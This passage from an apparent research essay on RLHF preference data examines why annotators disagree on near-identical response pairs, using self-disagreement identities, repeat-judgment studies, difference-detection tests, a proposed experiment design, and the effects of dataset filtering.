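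Another experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests why the larger models gained so little. When the researchers reversed 30% of the training labels, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. The lower figure is a serious loss, since a model that started at 70% accuracy would keep 71% of it just by guessing. But in most cases the wrong labels did little harm, so removing some guessed labels may not have helped the models much.

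As Shen and colleagues added noise, predictions moved towards 50–50 faster for HH-RLHF than for some of the other datasets. They take this as a sign that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. That would fit a link between similarity and disagreement, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in who labeled them.

A filter of this kind would probably remove both Pair 1 and Pair 2, because neither edit changes the embedding much. Losing Pair 1 does no harm, since any preference between its responses is likely to be a guess, but Pair 2 is valuable. Bradley–Terry training depends only on the difference between two scores, so whatever the responses share cancels out and the model learns only from the wrong temperature. If the same mistake appeared in one of two unrelated essays, the model might learn from differences in length or tone instead.

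D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made a similar argument for CLAIR and tested it by training a language model on four versions of the same 32,000 prompts. Word overlap here is the share of distinct tokens that appear in both responses.

| How they made the pairs | Word overlap | Average character edits |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model revises the answer (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 |
| A judge model chooses between two answers from the model in training | 39% | 1,258 |
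| A judge model chooses between answers from other models | 18% | 1,203 |
| A stronger model writes a new answer, which counts as better | 24% | 1,607 |

CLAIR's pairs were the most similar on both measures and gave the best results. The most informative comparison is with the new answers from the stronger model, because the same model wrote the better response in both cases but only CLAIR kept it close to the original. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that this closer contrast was the main reason for CLAIR's success.

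This doesn't necessarily conflict with the gains that Shen and colleagues found for their smallest model. Annotators labeled the similar pairs in HH-RLHF and may have guessed on many of them, while the labels in CLAIR came from how the pairs were made. Similar pairs are probably useful when their labels are reliable and harmful when the labels are guesses. Giving similar pairs less weight, as in the ratings adjusted by separability, would waste less data than dropping them, but it would still treat Pairs 1 and 2 alike.

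## Telling indistinguishable pairs from hard ones

Researchers need to know why annotators split before they can decide what to do with the labels on similar pairs. Suppose ten people judge two nearly identical responses and five choose each one. The annotators may have missed the difference, or seen it and not cared. One response may have been better in a way that was hard to detect, or the annotators may have wanted different things. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from the votes or a similarity score. Even a strong correlation between similarity and disagreement wouldn't identify the cause, because some features of prompts and models make both responses more alike and votes more even.

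### Shared causes

Easy prompts are one example, because two models often give the same correct answer. Tang and colleagues, who found more draws on easy prompts, also tested whether draws are informative about the models. They ran four rating systems on their Chatbot Arena votes and skipped the update after every draw. The ratings then predicted votes slightly better, with average relative gains of 0.5% to 3.0%, while skipping the same number of random votes made almost no difference. If draws mainly showed that two models were equally strong, skipping them should have made the predictions worse.

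Using the same model for both responses has a similar effect. Qiu and colleagues found that two responses from the same model were more alike than responses from different models on all 25 measures they used. Same-model responses differed in length by 486 characters on average, compared with 1,511 for responses from different models. Same-model pairs also tend to be close in quality.

Short answers limit how far two responses can differ. Two answers of 50 characters can be at most 50 edits apart, and neither has much room to be more detailed than the other. Short answers are also quick to read, so without controlling for length, similarity might appear to speed up judgments.

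Prompt difficulty can make similarity and disagreement correlate even when similarity has no effect on disagreement. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, 80% of pairs are similar, and disagreement is 0.45 for both similar and dissimilar pairs. On hard prompts, 20% of pairs are similar, and disagreement is 0.30 for both. Across all prompts, disagreement is 0.42 on similar pairs and 0.33 on dissimilar ones, because most of the similar pairs come from easy prompts.

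### Asking the same annotator twice

Comparing pairs within one prompt removes this problem but doesn't explain why annotators split on a particular pair. Repeat judgments can partly explain this. Self-disagreement is the chance that an annotator chooses differently when shown the same pair again (one minus test–retest agreement). Saravanan and colleagues proved that it has a simple relationship to disagreement between annotators.

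Count a choice of the first response as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. The product of two choices is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is (1 − average product) / 2. For two different annotators, the average product is μ², where μ is the average lean towards the first response. For one annotator judging twice, it is μ² + τ, where τ is the variance of the lean across annotators. Subtracting one chance from the other gives

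disagreement between annotators − self-disagreement = τ / 2

A τ of 0 means that everyone has the same lean. The table shows three pairs on which the vote is 50–50:

| Annotators | Disagreement between annotators | Self-disagreement | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half choose the first response 80% of the time, half 20% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Half always choose the first response, half always the second | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

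Repeat judgments therefore separate pure guessing from fully divided taste, even though the votes look the same, but they don't separate guessing from a hard comparison. Saravanan and colleagues show why with two imaginary populations. In one, annotators always have a strict preference, but its direction is random each time. In the other, they never have a preference, and the interface forces them to guess. Disagreement and self-disagreement are both 0.50 in each population. Annotators in the first might see conflicting evidence in two long answers and weigh it differently on each reading, while those in the second might see no difference, or see one and not care.

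A hard comparison can also look like a difference in taste. If half the annotators firmly believe that water boils at 110 °C, they will always choose the wrong response in Pair 2, while the other half choose the right one. Self-disagreement is then zero, as it would be if the two groups liked different styles. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ measures any stable difference between people, including different interpretations of the task.

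Annotators' habits can also distort the result. Suppose annotators who see no difference always click the response on the left. If each person sees the same order both times, the habit looks like a firm preference. If the order is always reversed on the second showing, they pick a different response each time, so self-disagreement rises to 1 and the estimate of τ is negative, which is impossible for a variance. Choosing the order at random for each showing brings self-disagreement back to 0.50.

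### Remembered answers

The identity assumes that an annotator's second answer doesn't depend on the first, except through their lean. This fails when annotators remember their first answer. Suppose everyone guesses on a pair, but 40% remember their guess and repeat it when they see the pair again. Self-disagreement falls to 0.30, and τ appears to be 0.40 although nobody has a stable preference.

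Few studies guard against this. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen of those gave too little information to work out how much time passed between the two judgments, and most of the others collected both judgments in the same session.

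A longer gap between labeling rounds reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their minds. Two weeks may be a reasonable compromise. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) tested gaps of two to eight weeks for hate-speech labels and found no further decline in self-agreement after the first two weeks, although it had few data points.

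People may also remember less about their choices than this concern suggests. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants did not report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 people reported none.

But the page showed only one response, and some participants who didn't report a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice. They might have remembered that choice if they had seen both responses side by side again, as annotators do in a repeat judgment.

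Wu's experiment also suggests that researchers shouldn't rely on explanations to show what annotators noticed. Explanations for swapped choices were similar in length and timing to those for genuine choices. One participant chose an answer about Venus as the "morning star", then praised the rejected answer for its accuracy, though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. An annotator who guessed between two near-copies could probably give a convincing reason afterwards.

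### How often people contradict themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the most direct figures for chatbot responses. Ten people repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% for "much better" choices and 58.6% for "slightly better" ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

These rates are somewhat better than they look. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a repeat judgment counted as consistent only if it favored the same response. If people declared ties at the study's usual rate of 18% and otherwise picked a side at random, they would be consistent 41% of the time rather than 50%.

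Inconsistency in this study is unlikely to come from indistinguishable pairs, because the researchers selected pairs with substantial differences. It could come from near-ties or hard comparisons. Each participant judged responses to their own questions, based on their own personal details, so no two people judged the same pair and there is no figure for disagreement between annotators. Without one, the identity can't be used to calculate how much of the variation came from stable differences in taste.

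Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues measured both quantities, though for labels on single texts rather than preference pairs. Sixteen crowdworkers completed four labelling tasks twice, two weeks apart. In the two tasks with only two possible labels, the identity gives the following results:

| Task | Disagreement between annotators | Self-disagreement | Share due to stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
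| Is the text offensive? | 0.317 | 0.256 | 19% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 0.238 | 0.195 | 18% |

In both tasks, annotators contradicted themselves almost as often as they contradicted each other. If the same is true of preference pairs, researchers who treat every split vote as a difference in taste will often be wrong. However, both tasks used items chosen because annotators were known to disagree on them, and carelessness may explain some of the inconsistency.

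They also tested whether repeats could identify why annotators disagreed on individual items. They expected people to agree with themselves but not with each other on subjective items, and to do neither on ambiguous ones. Two researchers independently classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and resolved their differences by discussion with a third. These classifications had no clear relationship to either kind of agreement. This is weak evidence against using repeats, since the two researchers had barely agreed with each other on two of the four tasks (kappas of 0.02 and 0.11). But their low agreement shows that people can't reliably diagnose the cause of a disagreement just by reading the item.

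In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared ratings that the same person had given to similar items in two existing datasets. They counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. This was true of 136 of 683 comparisons in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%), where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

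In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and response were the same each time. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference to report. They classified another 14 (32%) as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

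All 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the 57% figure does not mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also separated the two main categories by judging whether the content gave people a plausible basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that they classified every inconsistency on generic content as a non-attitude. Finally, the cases involved ratings rather than choices between two responses. A person might use the scale differently from one day to the next but still always choose the same response from a pair.

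### Tests for what repeats miss

A simple way to find out whether annotators notice a difference is to ask "Are these responses the same or different?" before asking which is better. Some people will answer "different" without having seen anything, so the test should include identical pairs, which Qiu and colleagues used as attention checks. Let H be the share of people who answer "different" on the real pair and F the share who do so on identical pairs. If people who miss the difference answer "different" at rate F, then the chance of noticing is

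q = (H − F) / (1 − F)

Suppose H is 40% and F is 10%. Then q is 0.33, so about a third of annotators noticed the difference. If 60% of the forced choices went to the first response, and everyone who missed the difference guessed with equal odds, the annotators who noticed it must have chosen the first response 80% of the time, a much stronger preference than the overall 60–40 split.

Asking people whether two responses differ may make them look for differences more carefully than they normally would. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking one group that question and another group which response they prefer, as long as both groups are from the same population. The first group may still notice more than the second, so q is best treated as an upper estimate.

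Highlighting the changed words spares annotators most of the search for differences. If they split evenly on Pair 2 because they skimmed it, highlighting "100" and "110" should make the vote one-sided. Highlighting the missing space should leave the vote on Pair 1 even, unless annotators care about spacing once they see it. But highlighting can also make a trivial change seem important, and it works only for near-copies, since almost every word in a full paraphrase would be highlighted.

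Raters should do better with more time if a comparison takes effort, and experts should do better than non-experts if it takes knowledge. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied people labelling techniques of social influence and found that experts agreed more than non-experts, both with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.40 against 0.29) and with themselves (0.51 against 0.39).

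Agreement among experts doesn't prove that they have found the better response, because shared training can give them the same tastes. The test is most convincing when one response contains a known error and the votes move towards the correct response. Experts also sometimes disagree with each other, as in the MultiPref labels.

Annotators can also report their own uncertainty if the interface lets them. Saravanan and colleagues proved that a single "no preference" option reveals only the total share of people without a preference, while separate options reveal how that total breaks down. Useful options would be "I see no difference", "they differ but are equally good" and "I cannot decide which is better".

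Asking the same people again with these options shows whether each person chooses them consistently. If copy editors always have a preference on Pair 1 and everyone else always answers "no difference", then whether someone notices the space depends on the person rather than on chance.

The table gives the expected result of each test on a pair that splits a forced vote evenly.

| Test | Indistinguishable pair | Near-tie | Hard comparison | Divided taste |
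|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator judges twice | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent, unless errors are stable | Consistent |
| "Same or different?" | Mostly "same" | "Different" | Usually "different" | "Different" |
| Highlighted changes | More people notice; vote may shift | Still even | Shifts if the key detail was hard to find | Still even |
| More time or experts | Little change unless people find the difference | Still even | Shifts towards the better response | Still even |
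| Separate options | "No difference" | "Equally good" | "Cannot decide" or a mistaken choice | Most people pick a side |

No single test is enough to separate indistinguishable pairs from hard ones, because the two overlap when the difficulty lies in spotting the difference. In a hypothetical pair, two 300-word answers are identical except that one has a wrong figure in its last paragraph. Most people answer "same", so the pair is indistinguishable to them. Once the figure is highlighted, 90% choose the correct answer, which shows that the quality gap was real. If the only difference had been a comma, highlighting it would probably have left the vote even. For training a reward model, the first pair is worth labelling again with the highlight, while the second can be recorded as a tie.

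### A study that would answer the question

Researchers could find out what similarity adds by building pairs in which similarity and the quality gap vary independently. They could use 100 prompts with five levels of similarity, from near-copies to complete rewrites, and three quality gaps: none, small and large. A mistake in one response would create each small or large gap, and the same mistake would be used at every level of similarity. This gives 15 pairs per prompt, or 1,500 in total. A separate group would rate the responses one at a time to check that each gap stayed about the same size across the similarity levels.

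If 150 annotators each judged one pair per prompt, every pair would get ten judgments, and no annotator would see a prompt twice in the first round. Four annotators per pair could then repeat their judgments two weeks later. At 50 cents each, the 21,000 judgments would cost $10,500. Smaller groups could do the same-or-different and highlighting tests without affecting the main votes.

Ten votes are too few to tell whether a single pair is indistinguishable or just hard. When annotators all guess, for example, their self-disagreement is 0.50, and it takes about 200 repeats to reliably distinguish that from 0.40. This design would have 400 repeats for each combination of similarity and gap, spread over 100 prompts.

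Researchers would also need to avoid a bias in the usual estimate of disagreement. If they put the observed vote share of ten annotators into 2p(1 − p), an evenly split population gives an average of 0.45 instead of 0.50, because the formula in effect also compares each annotator's vote with itself. Saravanan and colleagues calculate that this lowers the estimate of τ by 0.10. Averaging over more pairs doesn't help, but comparing each annotator only with the others does.

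For any two annotators who judged the same pair, the model could be

log-odds of disagreement = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G) + b₄S² + prompt effect + annotator effects

where S is similarity and G is the quality gap. The prompt effect allows some prompts to cause more disagreement at every level of similarity, and the annotator effects do the same for people. Each judgment appears in several comparisons, so the analysis must not treat those comparisons as independent.

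The interaction S × G lets the effect of similarity vary with the gap. Leaving aside the curved term, suppose b₁ is 0.2 and b₃ is −0.6. Similarity then slightly raises disagreement when the gap is 0 but lowers it when the gap is 1. If the average gap were a third of a point, a model without the interaction could show almost no effect of similarity. Thurstone's formula predicts a negative b₃ when annotators notice the differences, because errors that cancel out reduce disagreement more when the gap is larger.

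The squared term S² allows disagreement to be high for both near-copies and very different responses. A positive b₄ would support the predicted U-shape if the curve's lowest point falls within the range of the data. But a quadratic curve is symmetrical, and disagreement might fall steeply over the first few edits and then rise slowly. The five levels should therefore be closer together among the near-copies, and researchers should also plot the average disagreement at each level without assuming a curve.

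The same design could test response time, with word count and position in the session as additional predictors. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* found that people worked significantly faster in the repeated round than in the first, so a quicker second judgment doesn't show that the choice became easier.

Edited pairs are not typical of preference data. Adding pairs with both responses from one model, and pairs with responses from two models, would show how often indistinguishable and hard pairs occur in practice.

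### Datasets that drop disagreement

Existing datasets could save some of this work, but many no longer contain the annotator disagreement that researchers want to predict. For example, Wang and colleagues filtered HelpSteer3-Preference much as they had filtered HelpSteer2-Preference. They kept only the three closest labels on each pair and dropped pairs where even those differed by more than 2 points on a scale from −3 to 3. Weighted kappa on the remaining data is 0.89.

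Suppose five annotators give a pair the labels 3, 2, 1, −1 and −3. Three favor one response and two favor the other, so two annotators drawn at random from the five would disagree about which response is better 60% of the time. The filter keeps 3, 2 and 1, which makes the preference look unanimous.

Filtering can create a false link between similarity and disagreement. Suppose annotators split on 40% of both similar and dissimilar pairs. The splits on similar pairs are all mild, such as 1, 1 and −1, so the filter keeps them. Half of the splits on dissimilar pairs are strong, such as 3, 3 and −3, so the filter drops those. Annotators would then appear to split on 40% of similar pairs but only 25% of the remaining dissimilar pairs.

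Removing inconsistent annotators is also risky. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter changed whose opinions counted as well as how noisy the ratings were. In a study of similarity, such a filter would also remove many people who guess when they see no difference.

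Researchers who want to predict disagreement therefore need each annotator's original labels, including ties and labels later discarded as outliers. They can still exclude annotators who fail attention checks, provided they set the rule before looking at the votes and report the results with and without them.
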